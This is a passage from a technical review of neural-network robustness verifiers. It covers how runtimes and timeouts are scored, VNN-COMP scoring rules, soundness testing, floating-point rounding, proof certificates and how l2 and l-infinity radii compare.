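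A simple correction is to treat every "unknown" as a timeout before taking the median. For FGP on mnist20x3, this would move the median up by at most four places in the ordered list of 100 runs.

### Counting timeouts in the mean

Suppose two tools run on the same five instances with a limit of 120 seconds per instance. Tool A takes one second on three of them and times out on the other two. Tool B takes 30 seconds on each.

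| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances decided | 3 | 5 | B |
| Median | 1 s | 30 s | A |
| Mean, each timeout counted as 120 s | 48.6 s | 30 s | B |
| Mean, each timeout counted as 240 s | 96.6 s | 30 s | B |

The last row is the PAR-2 score, short for "penalised average runtime". For a time limit T and a penalty factor k,

PAR-k = (total time on solved instances + k × T × number of unsolved instances) / number of all instances.

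PAR-1 counts a timeout as the time limit T, and PAR-2 counts it as 2T. The higher penalty reflects that the run would have taken longer than T, but the factor of two is a convention, because nobody knows how much longer. An "unknown" or a crash should get the same penalty, since otherwise a verifier could improve its score by giving up early.

The penalty and the time limit can both change which tool wins. With a 60-second limit, tool A would have a PAR-1 of 24.6, better than B's 30, but a PAR-2 of 48.6, worse than B's 30. With a 20-second limit, B would decide nothing and A would win on every measure.

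*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026), a study from another field, checks whether the choice of k affects the ranking by comparing three methods under PAR-k with k = 1, 2 and 10. The order was the same each time, but it could not have changed, because the methods with more timeouts already had the worse PAR-1 scores and raising k adds more to their scores. The choice of k can change the order only when the tool with the better PAR-1 also times out more often.

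PAR-2 also makes large differences in speed look small. On mnist20x3, FGP left five images undecided, which gives it a PAR-2 of at least 12 seconds. GeoCert timed out on nine, and its PAR-2 can't exceed about 76 seconds, even if every finished run above its median took the full 120. FGP is about 900 times faster by the median but less than seven times faster by PAR-2. The median describes a typical image, so PAR-2 more closely reflects the time needed to work through the whole set.

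Timeouts can dominate a mean runtime even when they carry no penalty beyond the time limit. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König, Bosman and colleagues ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 instances from MNIST networks, with a limit of 3,600 seconds. They counted each timeout as 3,600 seconds and averaged over the 1,913 instances that at least one verifier solved. The mean was 1,964 seconds for the verifier Neurify and 263 seconds for VeriNet.

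Neurify's mean runtime is more than seven times VeriNet's, but nearly all of it comes from the 1,042 instances Neurify failed to solve. Neurify averaged about 7 seconds on the 871 instances it solved, and VeriNet averaged about 50 seconds on the 1,799 it solved. The overall means reflect VeriNet's higher success rate, about twice Neurify's, but not Neurify's much greater speed on the instances it solved.

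These means also depend on which other tools took part. A sixth verifier that solved some of the remaining 587 instances would have raised the means of the other five, because every newly included instance would have counted as 3,600 seconds for each of them.

### Averages over solved instances

Some papers leave out timeouts and average only over the instances that each verifier solved. A verifier can then look slower because it solves more instances. When Davis and Wu added their lemmas to Marabou, the number of MNIST instances it proved robust rose from 102 to 137, but the mean time on those instances rose from 12.8 to 37.7 seconds. If the original 102 took as long as before, an average of about 110 seconds on the 35 new ones, well within the 20-minute limit, would explain the whole increase. The extra probing probably contributed too, but the means don't show how much.

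The same bias can make a harder task look quicker. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, studied robustness when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. They ran an earlier verifier on an MNIST network with 384 neurons:

| Pixels that may change | Images proved robust | Mean time on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89 of 89 | 9.5 s |
| 4 | 78 of 85 | 109 s |
| 5 | 37 of 73 | 90.5 s |
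| 6 | 19 of 61 | 33.1 s |

Allowing a sixth pixel makes every proof harder, but the mean runtime falls by almost two thirds because the slow proofs now time out and are excluded from the average.

Comparing two verifiers only on instances that both solved removes this mismatch, since both means then cover the same set. But that set is limited to instances the weaker verifier can solve, which are mostly the ones that are easy for it. In the five-instance example, tool A would win with 1 second against 30, and its two failures would not be counted. On mnist40x3, GeoCert decided 27 of the 100 images, so a joint comparison with FGP could cover at most those 27. MIPVerify decided none, so it could not be compared with FGP this way.

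A cactus plot keeps more of the information than a median. It shows how many instances a verifier solved within each time limit. In the example, tool A's curve jumps to three at one second and stays there, while B's stays at zero until 30 seconds and then jumps to five. A is therefore the better choice for limits under 30 seconds, and B for longer ones. "Unknown" results don't help a tool here, because the plot counts only solved instances.

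A cactus plot doesn't show which instances a verifier solved, so two tools with identical curves may have solved different ones. The time scale also affects how large differences look, since a logarithmic axis gives the step from 0.1 to 1 second as much space as the step from 10 to 100. A plot that pools several benchmarks gives more weight to those with many instances. In the 2026 competition, a single benchmark of sentence classifiers has 1,080 of the 3,618 instances, so it makes up 30% of a plot covering all 30 benchmarks.

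### What else enters a runtime

Hardware affects all of these measures. FGP ran partly on a graphics card, and Fromherz and colleagues report no run without the card, so their medians don't show how much of FGP's lead comes from the algorithm. Processing several regions at once on the card made FGP up to twice as fast on large examples, but this is only part of the card's effect on speed.

A fair comparison between a processor and a graphics card is hard to define. A verifier such as Neurify can run a separate query on each processor core, while a graphics-card verifier normally uses the whole card for one query. On a machine with 32 cores and enough memory, a processor-based tool that takes 32 seconds per query can finish 32 queries in 32 seconds. A graphics-card tool that takes one second per query finishes the same number in that time, but its median runtime is 32 times shorter. König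 and colleagues limited each processor-based run to one core and reported the two kinds of verifier both together and separately.

Davis and Wu gave Marabou 4 cores and alpha,beta-CROWN 96 cores and a graphics card, but this doesn't bias their results because they compared each tool only with its own earlier version. They also counted the states each search visited, which depends much less on the machine. State counts can't replace runtimes, however. On one CIFAR-10 network, the lemmas cut alpha,beta-CROWN's average from about 9,100 states to 2,650 (71%), while its average time on robust instances fell by only 10%.

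If more than half the instances in a benchmark are so easy that startup takes up most of the runtime, the median mainly measures startup. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists the time of each run. On a series of easy aircraft collision-avoidance instances, alpha,beta-CROWN took between 6.35 and 6.44 seconds each time, and nnenum took between 1.10 and 1.46. Times this constant probably consist mostly of loading software and the network. On a harder instance in the same series, alpha,beta-CROWN took 9.80 seconds and nnenum took 5.78. Subtracting each tool's shortest time leaves 3.45 seconds for alpha,beta-CROWN and 4.68 for nnenum, which makes alpha,beta-CROWN the faster of the two.

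Papers also differ in which parts of verification they time. Hadad and colleagues limited alpha,beta-CROWN to 45 seconds per query, but the limit applied only to branch and bound.

Results also depend on which solver is licensed and how it is tuned. MIPVerify, for example, did worse with the free solver GLPK. König, van Rijn and Hoos used an automatic search to find better solver settings and combined several of them. This cut processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, another verifier based on mixed-integer programming. A threefold difference between two such tools could therefore come from their settings alone.

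Smaller differences in runtime are even less reliable. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), changing one alpha,beta-CROWN setting from 5 to 10 did not change the number of solved instances on any of the six sets of networks, but the reported time fell by 11% on the CIFAR-100 networks and rose by 18% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

The time limit often depends on how much computing time is available. Deng and colleagues gave most runs 1,800 seconds, while one of the earlier papers they compare with allowed five hours. For one CIFAR-10 network, their machine couldn't run the earlier verifier, so they took its results from the published table and counted anything above 1,800 seconds as a timeout. They sensibly left out the earlier verifier's mean time because the machines differed, but that difference also affects the number of images they did report, since a run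 that takes 1,900 seconds on one computer may take 1,700 on another.

### The 2026 competition's answers

The competition described by Ladner and colleagues deals with several of these problems through its rules. Each team chose one of three rented cloud machines of equal cost:

| Virtual processors | Main memory | Graphics card | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
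| 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |

The organisers measured startup overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. They used these figures only to adjust the time limits. The adjustment matters for the sentence classifiers, which have a 20-second limit, because ACT would otherwise lose more than half of that time to startup.

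A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed. The organisers check submitted counterexamples before awarding points. They then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so that every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has.

These rules avoid the distortions of medians and means, but tools that solve every instance all get the same score. On the collision-avoidance benchmark, alpha,beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (a verifier written largely by an AI model) each solved all 186 instances and scored 100.

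Speed still affects the results because each instance has a time limit. The limits for a benchmark should not add up to more than six hours, so the collision-avoidance instances got 116 seconds each, although some had originally taken days. The CORA benchmark, which includes MNIST networks, allows 30 seconds for each of its 180 instances, or 1.5 hours in total. Its proposers chose a short limit to encourage fast verification. A tool that needs two minutes to decide each instance would get no credit on this benchmark.

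The overhead correction is also incomplete. NeuralSAT's measured overhead was 3.2 seconds, but it took between 11.1 and 11.5 seconds on each of the first 15 collision-avoidance instances. Most of that time is probably another fixed delay that doesn't show up on trivial networks, such as an initial phase of set length. With time limits of around two minutes, this delay hardly affects the score, but it would make up most of a median runtime.

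Equal rental cost is a reasonable basis for comparing a processor with a graphics card, but it doesn't account for software licences. The four highest-scoring tools all list an external licence. Three list Gurobi, and PyRAT lists a closed-source licence that is free for academic research. Under the rules, tools are also timed on one instance after another, so a tool that uses a single core leaves the other 63 virtual processors of the largest machine idle. The organisers are considering a batch mode for future competitions, which would let such a tool work on many instances at once.

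Tuning remains the largest difference between the competition and ordinary use. Developers see the benchmarks in advance and supply their own settings, whereas König and colleagues ran every tool with its defaults, as a new user would. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, but most teams don't claim this. The competition therefore shows how many instances a tool can decide on a machine of a given price after its developers have tuned it for the task. The tools may rank differently for someone with a new MNIST network and no time for tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future years.

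## What does agreement between verifiers prove?

A fast verdict is useful only if it is right. For most MNIST instances nobody knows the true answer in advance, so papers often check a new verifier by comparing its verdicts with an older one's. Agreement is the share of jointly decided instances on which the two verdicts match:

agreement = (both "robust" + both "not robust") / (instances that both verifiers decided).

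Two sound verifiers given the same question must agree 100% of the time. If one returned "robust" and the other "not robust", at least one verdict would be false, because the label can't both hold over the whole ball and change somewhere inside it. Even 99% agreement is therefore a bad result, since a single contradiction means that something has gone wrong. Full agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because both verifiers can make the same mistake.

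### How many instances the figure covers

The denominator includes only instances that both verifiers decided. For their l2 comparison, Fromherz and colleagues published totals for each network, not a verdict for each image, so we can give only a range for the number of images that both FGP and GeoCert decided.

| Network | Decided by FGP | Decided by GeoCert | Decided by both |
|---|---|---|---|
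| mnist20x3 | 95 | 91 | 86 to 90 |
| mnist20x6 | 88 | 58 | 46 to 58 |
| mnist20x9 | 60 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| mnist40x3 | 60 | 27 | 0 to 22 |
| fmnist200x4* | 95 | 59 | 54 to 59 |
| fmnist200x6* | 78 | 33 | 11 to 33 |
| fmnist100x20* | 93 | 50 | 43 to 49 |

On mnist20x3, FGP left five of the 100 images undecided and GeoCert left nine, so both decided at least 86 of the same images. If all their verdicts are correct, they have at most 90 decided images in common, 82 robust and 8 non-robust. On mnist40x3, even perfect agreement would cover at most 22 of 100 images.

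The mix of verdicts also affects how to interpret an agreement rate. In the l-infinity test on mnist20x3, GeoCert returned 95 "robust" and 5 "not robust" verdicts, so a program that printed "robust" for every image would agree with it 95% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of verdict would show that the program matched all of the "robust" verdicts and none of the others.

The same test included ERAN, a verifier that computes an outer estimate of the network's possible outputs and calls a constraint solver if the estimate is too loose. ERAN decided all 100 images on each of six networks. GeoCert also decided all 100 on three of them, and its totals matched ERAN's on all three. On the other three, GeoCert timed out on one to three images each, but its totals were still consistent with full agreement.

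Equal totals don't prove that the verdicts match image by image. Two tools that each split 100 images 95 to 5 could contradict each other on as many as ten of them. But the contradictions would have to cancel out on all six networks, which is unlikely. GeoCert and ERAN also work in very different ways, so they are less likely to share a mistake than two similar tools would be.

### Checking a published claim

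Fromherz and colleagues claim that FGP matches GeoCert wherever GeoCert terminates, except on three non-robust images for mnist40x3. This can be true only if the claim excludes images on which FGP timed out.

GeoCert found 11 counterexamples on that network and FGP found 6, so FGP missed at least five of GeoCert's. FGP returned "unknown" on three images, which is probably where the "three" comes from, so at least two other missed counterexamples must be among its 37 timeouts. The claim has no exception for mnist20x3, where GeoCert found one more counterexample than FGP, so the missing image must be FGP's only timeout there.

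The claim appears beside results for the four MNIST networks and may not have been meant to cover Fashion-MNIST. If it was, it would still not hold with timeouts excluded. On fmnist100x20*, GeoCert found eight counterexamples, while FGP found seven and had no timeouts. If all the verdicts are correct, FGP must have returned "unknown" on at least one image that GeoCert showed to be non-robust.

These mismatched counts are compatible with 100% agreement on every network, because the agreement rate excludes undecided images. But the claim overstates how many of GeoCert's results FGP could reproduce. On mnist40x3, FGP matched at most 6 of GeoCert's 11 counterexamples, or 55%.

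### What a contradiction can mean

A contradiction between two verifiers can come from a bug, a rounding error or a difference in the questions they were answering. It makes sense to check for a difference in the questions first, since both tools can be correct in that case.

One tool may restrict pixels to values between 0 and 1 while the other does not. The second could then return a counterexample with a pixel at −0.05, which lies outside the region that the first searched. Two correct tools can also disagree if only one of them counts a tie as a counterexample. In the small network with two hidden neurons, this happens only at an l-infinity radius of exactly 0.625.

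The choice of reference label can affect far more images. On fmnist100x20*, a verifier that requires the network to predict the true label would return "not robust" for the 25 misclassified images among the 86 that FGP proved robust. If it decided all 86, the two tools would agree on 71% of them, although neither had made an error. Different norms can also produce opposite verdicts that are both correct.

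A shared file format reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The competition's original format for properties, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team had to write its own. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

### Matching verdicts can both be wrong

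Agreement matters mainly for "robust" verdicts. One valid counterexample proves a "not robust" verdict, so the same verdict from a second tool adds nothing. Two tools that both return "robust" may have missed the same counterexample.

Verifiers are more likely to agree on a wrong verdict if they share methods or software. According to both the 2025 and 2026 competition reports, the best tools now combine linear bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch and bound. Among the 2026 entries, Bright's cites the papers behind alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN for its method, and those for alpha,beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both list the solver Gurobi. If Gurobi accepted a slightly wrong bound, the error could affect both tools. Matching verdicts from three such tools are therefore weaker evidence than matching verdicts from three independent ones.

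The choice of instances can also hide mistakes. To make a 2026 benchmark of image transformers harder, its proposers removed instances on which an attack found a counterexample. They warn that the remaining set may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool that always returned "robust" might never be contradicted there. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they kept about 18% of instances with adversarial examples to catch false "robust" verdicts. But an attack can find these counterexamples, and most verifiers begin with an attack, so counterexamples that attacks miss would be a harder test.

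### Robust instances built by hand

A better test uses instances whose correct answer is known by construction. Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT, a framework for this, and ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances with a limit of 600 seconds each. The instances all use l-infinity balls or the equivalent for their input type.

| Construction | Instances | Why the label should hold over the whole ball |
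|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | A mixed-integer program finds the distance to the nearest change of label, and the instance uses a smaller radius |
| Constant on the ball | 5 | The early layers send every input in the ball to the same point, so the later layers always produce the same scores |
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | At least one neuron in each pair is always on, which keeps the label's score above zero, the score of every rival |
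| Corners | 22 | Each rival's score is a convex function, so it is highest at a corner of the ball, and the corners are safe |
| Contracting layers | 50 | Each convolutional layer shrinks changes to its input until they are too small to alter the label |
| Paired biases | 46 | Two neurons share an input but have different biases, so the one with the larger bias never has the smaller output |
| Softmax attention | 17 | The output of an attention layer, the main component of language models, cannot move far enough to close the margin |
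| Linear attention | 18 | One part of the input always gets most of the layer's weight, which limits how far the output can move |
| Polynomial network | 22 | A numerical search finds no decision boundary inside the ball |

The exclusive pairs show how an instance can be easy to prove by hand but hard for a verifier. For a single input x between −1 and 1, let z1 = 0.1 + x and z2 = 0.1 − x. They add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the label's score is the larger of ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2), and every rival scores zero, the network is robust with a margin of at least 0.1.

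Interval arithmetic puts both z1 and z2 between −0.9 and 1.1, so it allows both neurons to be off at the same time. The resulting lower bound on the margin is zero, which doesn't prove robustness. The larger instances use up to 128 such pairs, and a verifier that treats the neurons separately may have to split on many of them.

Some labels are better supported than others. For the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues started a numerical minimiser from 50 random points in the ball and discarded an instance if the squared margin fell below 0.000001. Passing this test is good evidence of robustness but not proof, because the search could miss a small piece of the boundary. The exact-radius labels come from a mixed-integer solver, which is itself a kind of verifier and works within numerical tolerances. The other 172 labels rest on short mathematical arguments that need no solver.

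### False "not robust" verdicts

The exact-radius instances test a verifier close to the point where the right answer changes. Troxell and colleagues compute the radius r* at which some other class first ties with the label, then set ε to between 0.5 and 0.9999 times r*.

The small network shows how little room this leaves. Its exact l-infinity radius is 0.625, and near that radius the smallest margin in a ball of radius r is 2.5 − 4r. If ε is a fraction f of 0.625, the margin is 2.5(1 − f):

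| Fraction of the exact radius | Radius | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.624375 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9999 | 0.6249375 | 0.00025 |

A verifier that accepts small violations of its constraints could treat the last of these margins as zero and report a counterexample that doesn't exist.

On the 225 instances, Marabou returned five false "not robust" verdicts, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while alpha,beta-CROWN and PyRAT returned none. Marabou decided 127 instances, so about 4% of its verdicts were wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false verdicts mainly to numerical tolerances, and report that a fraction of 0.999 was enough to cause such errors in several verifiers.

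These instances are much closer to the boundary than a typical test image at a round-number radius, so the error rate on ordinary MNIST instances is probably lower. These errors would matter more in a search for the largest safe radius, because the search moves towards the boundary.

### False "robust" verdicts

A false "robust" verdict is more dangerous, because someone may rely on a guarantee that doesn't hold. The 225 instances could not reveal this error, since "robust" is the right answer to all of them. Troxell and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with radii slightly larger than r*, where a counterexample must exist. One popular verifier, which they don't name, returned "robust" on some of these instances.

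The cause was an error in how the program combined its results. An MNIST image is not robust if any of nine rival classes can match the label's score, so the verifier has to rule out all nine. Before the main search, a mixed-integer routine checked them one after another but kept only the last result. If the third rival could match the label's score and the ninth could not, the routine returned "robust".

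If only one rival can win, the result would be wrong in eight of the nine positions that rival could occupy. The error appeared only when this optional routine was on, which may explain why nobody had noticed it. The developers have since fixed the routine. It now returns "not robust" as soon as it finds a rival that can win, and "robust" only after it has ruled out all nine. If it finds no winning rival but can't resolve every check, it returns "unknown".

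A comparison with other tools would have exposed this bug only if another verifier had found a counterexample on the same instance. If the others had timed out, agreement would still have been 100%.

SoundnessBench, which the alpha,beta-CROWN team proposed for the 2025 competition, systematically tests verifiers for false "robust" verdicts. Its small networks contain deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance had a counterexample that year, so any "robust" verdict probably indicated a bug. The networks use only common layers, so most tools can run them. The 2026 version adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

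SoundnessBench and the main VeriStress-GT set detect opposite errors, and a tool could pass either one by always giving the same answer. The benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas avoids this problem because half of its 100 instances are robust and half are not. But its networks are nothing like trained classifiers, so it may miss bugs that appear only with larger networks or other types of layer.

### Proofs about exact numbers, networks with rounding

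A verifier can be free of such bugs and still be wrong about the network as it runs on a computer. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the numbers the format can store in that range are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

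A neuron in an MNIST classifier may add up 784 products, and a GPU and a CPU may add them in different orders. Rounding can then make the sums differ, usually by a tiny amount that matters only if the margin is tiny too. But researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to get a false "robust" verdict from a verifier that is complete in theory.

Some tools guard against their own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state that it keeps its bounds sound in floating-point arithmetic, which a tool can do by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds then contain the exact real-valued output, but the deployed network computes a rounded version that depends on the machine and the software library. A proof about the real-valued network doesn't automatically cover that version. For a proof to cover it, the verifier would have to allow for every order of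 operations the deployed system might use, or the deployment would have to fix one order.

The organisers of the 2025 competition reran submitted counterexamples and found some that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years.

### How the competition settles disputes

When two tools disagree, the competition accepts the "not robust" verdict only if the tool that returned it supplies a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They cannot check a "robust" verdict this way, so they accept it unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

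Under the rules in the competition's 2025 report, a tool that reports a violation must prove it, so one valid counterexample outweighs any number of "robust" verdicts. Troxell and colleagues cite this report when they write that the competition uses majority voting if numerical tolerances lead verifiers to disagree, but the rules contain no such vote. Troxell and colleagues are right that an instance counts as robust if some tool reports it as robust and nobody finds a counterexample. A false "robust" verdict can therefore earn points.

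What counts as valid has changed. In 2025, the organisers scored the whole competition twice. Under the first standard, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly when they reran it. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The official places came from the exact standard, but the choice had a large effect on how many verdicts in the regular track counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance |
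|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

alpha,beta-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either standard. For the other five tools, the tolerance turned 433 "robust" verdicts from correct to incorrect, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

Some of those 433 verdicts may well have been true. A tolerance on the constraints slightly relaxes the problem the verifier had to solve, and a network can be robust on the original ball but have a counterexample just outside it. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct.

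The 2026 rules therefore treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must satisfy the original limits exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and place the result in one of three classes:

| Result of the rerun | Points for the "not robust" verdict | Can it refute another tool's "robust" verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The output violates the property exactly | Full | Yes |
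| The output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full | No |
| The output misses by more, or the input breaks a limit | Penalty | No |

Suppose ε is 0.99999 of the exact radius on the small network. The network is robust, but at the worst corner A exceeds B by only 0.000025. Because this gap is below 0.0001, a tool that submits the corner as a counterexample gets full points. A tool that proves robustness also gets full points, although the two verdicts contradict each other. At 0.999 of the radius, the gap would be 0.0025, and a tool that submitted the false counterexample would lose 150 points.

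The new rule stops a near miss from counting against a correct proof, although contradictions can still occur near the boundary. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise because the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, and a borderline counterexample could change class in another environment. They fixed the software versions so that others can reproduce the results, but the run still uses the processor of whichever machine each team chose.

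Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the 2026 regular track. Agate, an unfinished early version, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and alpha,beta-CROWN had one. These totals combine false verdicts with "not robust" verdicts that lacked a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many false guarantees each tool gave. A count of zero, such as PyRAT's or Vibecheck's, doesn't prove soundness, because a false "robust" verdict is counted only if another tool refutes it.

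Even when the correct answer to an instance is known, it doesn't yet decide the score. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed using known answers for scoring as a plan for future competitions. For now, a tool that wrongly returns "robust" on an instance with a hidden counterexample loses no points if every other tool misses the counterexample too.

### Proofs that another program can check

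A verifier could instead supply evidence for its "robust" verdicts. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a format in which each step of the search comes with a list of numbers that a small, separate program can check. Users then don't have to trust the verifier itself, however complicated it is.

The central object is a Farkas certificate, which proves that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. A certificate is a list of multipliers y, one for each inequality, such that

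y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves "0 ≤ a negative number", which is impossible. A related certificate proves that one inequality follows from others, and its multipliers must produce that inequality instead of a contradiction.

For the small network at an l-infinity radius of 0.6, three short lists are enough to prove robustness:

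1. With h1 off, a counterexample needs h2 ≤ −0.5, while a ReLU output satisfies −h2 ≤ 0. Multipliers 1 and 1 give 0 ≤ −0.5, so this branch is empty.
2. With h1 on, −x1 − x2 ≤ −0.5, and the ball gives x2 ≤ 0.6. Multipliers 1 and 2 give x2 − x1 ≤ 0.7. The input to h2 is therefore at least 0.3, so h2 is on as well.
3. With both neurons on, a counterexample needs −x1 − 3x2 ≤ −2.5. Adding x1 ≤ 0.6 and three times x2 ≤ 0.6 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so this branch is empty too.

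The checker also has to confirm that the inequalities describe the right network and that the branches cover every case. It calculates with fractions, such as 3/5 for 0.6, so its own arithmetic has no rounding error. A complete proof needs a certificate for every rival, and no certificate can exist for a rival that can win, so a format like this would also have exposed the bug that kept only the last of nine checks.

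The size of the proof depends mainly on how many branches the search needs. Gokavarapu proves that a certificate never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers for d variables. The mnist20x3 network has 784 pixels, 10 scores and two variables for each of its 60 neurons, so d is 914 and each branch needs at most 915 multipliers. A search with a million branches could still produce about 900 million multipliers, besides the certificates for tightened neuron bounds. In the worst case, the number of branches, and so the size of the proof, grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

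Checking a certificate takes only multiplication and addition, which should require much less computation than finding one. Producing it in the right form can take extra work, though, because fast verifiers compute with rounded numbers, and rounded multipliers rarely cancel every variable exactly. The verifier has to convert the multipliers to fractions and correct them, and this may fail if the original bound was only barely good enough.

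Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on proof production, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "robust" verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition. In 2026, alpha,beta-CROWN received credit for 1,982 such verdicts without having to supply proofs. Proofs would make those verdicts independent of the verifier's code, but the verdicts would still apply to the network in exact arithmetic. A guarantee for the deployed program would also need a bound on its rounding errors that is smaller than the proved margin.

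## Can verifiers that use different norms be compared fairly?

On the small network with two hidden neurons, the label at the origin is robust at radius 0.7 in l2 but not in l-infinity. A verifier that supports only l2 would return "robust" and one that supports only l-infinity would return "not robust", and both would be correct. If a results table listed both under "ε = 0.7" without naming the norm, they would appear to contradict each other.

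The same radius describes a larger set of inputs in l-infinity than in l2, because a square of half-width 0.7 contains the whole disc of radius 0.7 plus the corners outside it. A fair comparison would give the l-infinity verifier a smaller radius, but it isn't obvious how much smaller. For an MNIST image, reasonable choices differ by a factor of two.

### Which tools accept which norms

The problem arises because many verifiers handle only one norm.

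| Tool | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GeoCert | Yes, with a quadratic program per face | Yes, with a linear program per face |
| MIPVerify | Yes, with a quadratic solver | Yes |
| FGP | Yes | Yes, with a different distance formula |
| Reluplex | No | Yes |
| Marabou | No, as of 2020 | Yes |
| ERAN | No, as of 2020 | Yes |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | Its linear bounds extend to l2 | Yes |

The entries for Marabou and ERAN come from Fromherz and colleagues, who wrote before Marabou 2.0 was released. Marabou's original engine works with linear constraints, which cannot describe an l2 ball exactly.

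Linear bounds adapt to other norms more easily. Suppose a verifier has found a linear function c·x' + d that never exceeds the margin. Weng and colleagues use a formula that gives the minimum of such a function over a ball of radius ε around x:

c·x + d − ε‖c‖*

As in FGP's distance formula, ‖c‖* is the Euclidean length of c for l2 and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for l-infinity. In the small network, the margin with both neurons on is 2.5 − x1 − 3x2, so its minimum is 2.5 − √10·ε over a disc and 2.5 − 4ε over a square. The bounds in alpha,beta-CROWN are also linear functions, so the same formula applies to them.

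An interface can still restrict a tool to one norm. MathWorks documents a MATLAB function that calls alpha,beta-CROWN with a lower and an upper limit for each input value. These limits describe a box, so the call cannot express an l2 ball.

The competition's specification format has had a similar effect. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, let alone a limit on a sum of squares. Version 2.0 handles nonlinear operations, so in principle it should be able to express an l2 ball, though each tool would still have to support the constraint. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track also came in a 1.0 version, so none could depend on a quadratic input limit.

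Several of the image benchmarks explicitly use l-infinity. The vision transformer benchmark allows every pixel value to change by 1/255, and the benchmark for the 138-million-parameter network ranges from changing a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one value may change, l2 and l-infinity describe the same set of inputs, so a verifier for either norm could check the property.

### Three ways to match a radius

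Let r be the l2 radius, a the half-width of the l-infinity box and n the number of pixels. For MNIST, n is 784 and √n is 28. Fromherz and colleagues used r = 0.25 in their l2 tests.

One option is to choose the largest box that fits inside the ball. The farthest points of a box are its corners, where every pixel changes by a, so their straight-line distance from the centre is a√n. The box therefore fits if

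a ≤ r/√n.

An l2 ball of radius r = 0.25 can contain a box of half-width at most 0.25/28, or about 0.0089. The corners of a box of half-width 0.01 are 0.28 from its center, so the smallest l2 ball that contains it has radius 0.28.

Another option is to give the ball and the box equal volume. The volume of the box is (2a)ⁿ and that of the ball is π^(n/2)·rⁿ/Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. Setting them equal gives

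a = r√π / (2·Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n)).

With 784 pixels, Γ(393) is 392 factorial, and the matching half-width is about 0.0184.

The third option compares how soon each shape touches a decision boundary as it grows. FGP's formula for the distance to a plane with weights w divides by their Euclidean length, ‖w‖₂, in l2 and by the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁, in l-infinity. The two shapes therefore touch a flat boundary together if

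a = r·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁.

If the weights are drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is close to √(2n/π), or about 22.3, and the matching half-width is about 0.011.

| Matching rule | Box for an l2 radius of 0.25 | l2 radius for a box of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Box just fits inside the ball | 0.0089 | 0.28 |
| Equal distance to a flat boundary with Gaussian weights | 0.0112 | 0.223 |
| Equal volume | 0.0184 | 0.136 |

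Fromherz and colleagues used a half-width of 0.01 for their l-infinity tests and wrote that this box "contains roughly the same volume" as their l2 ball. By the volume formula, the half-width would have to be 1.84 times as large for the volumes to match. The difference applies in each of the 784 dimensions, so the ball's volume is about 1.84^784, or 10^207, times the box's.

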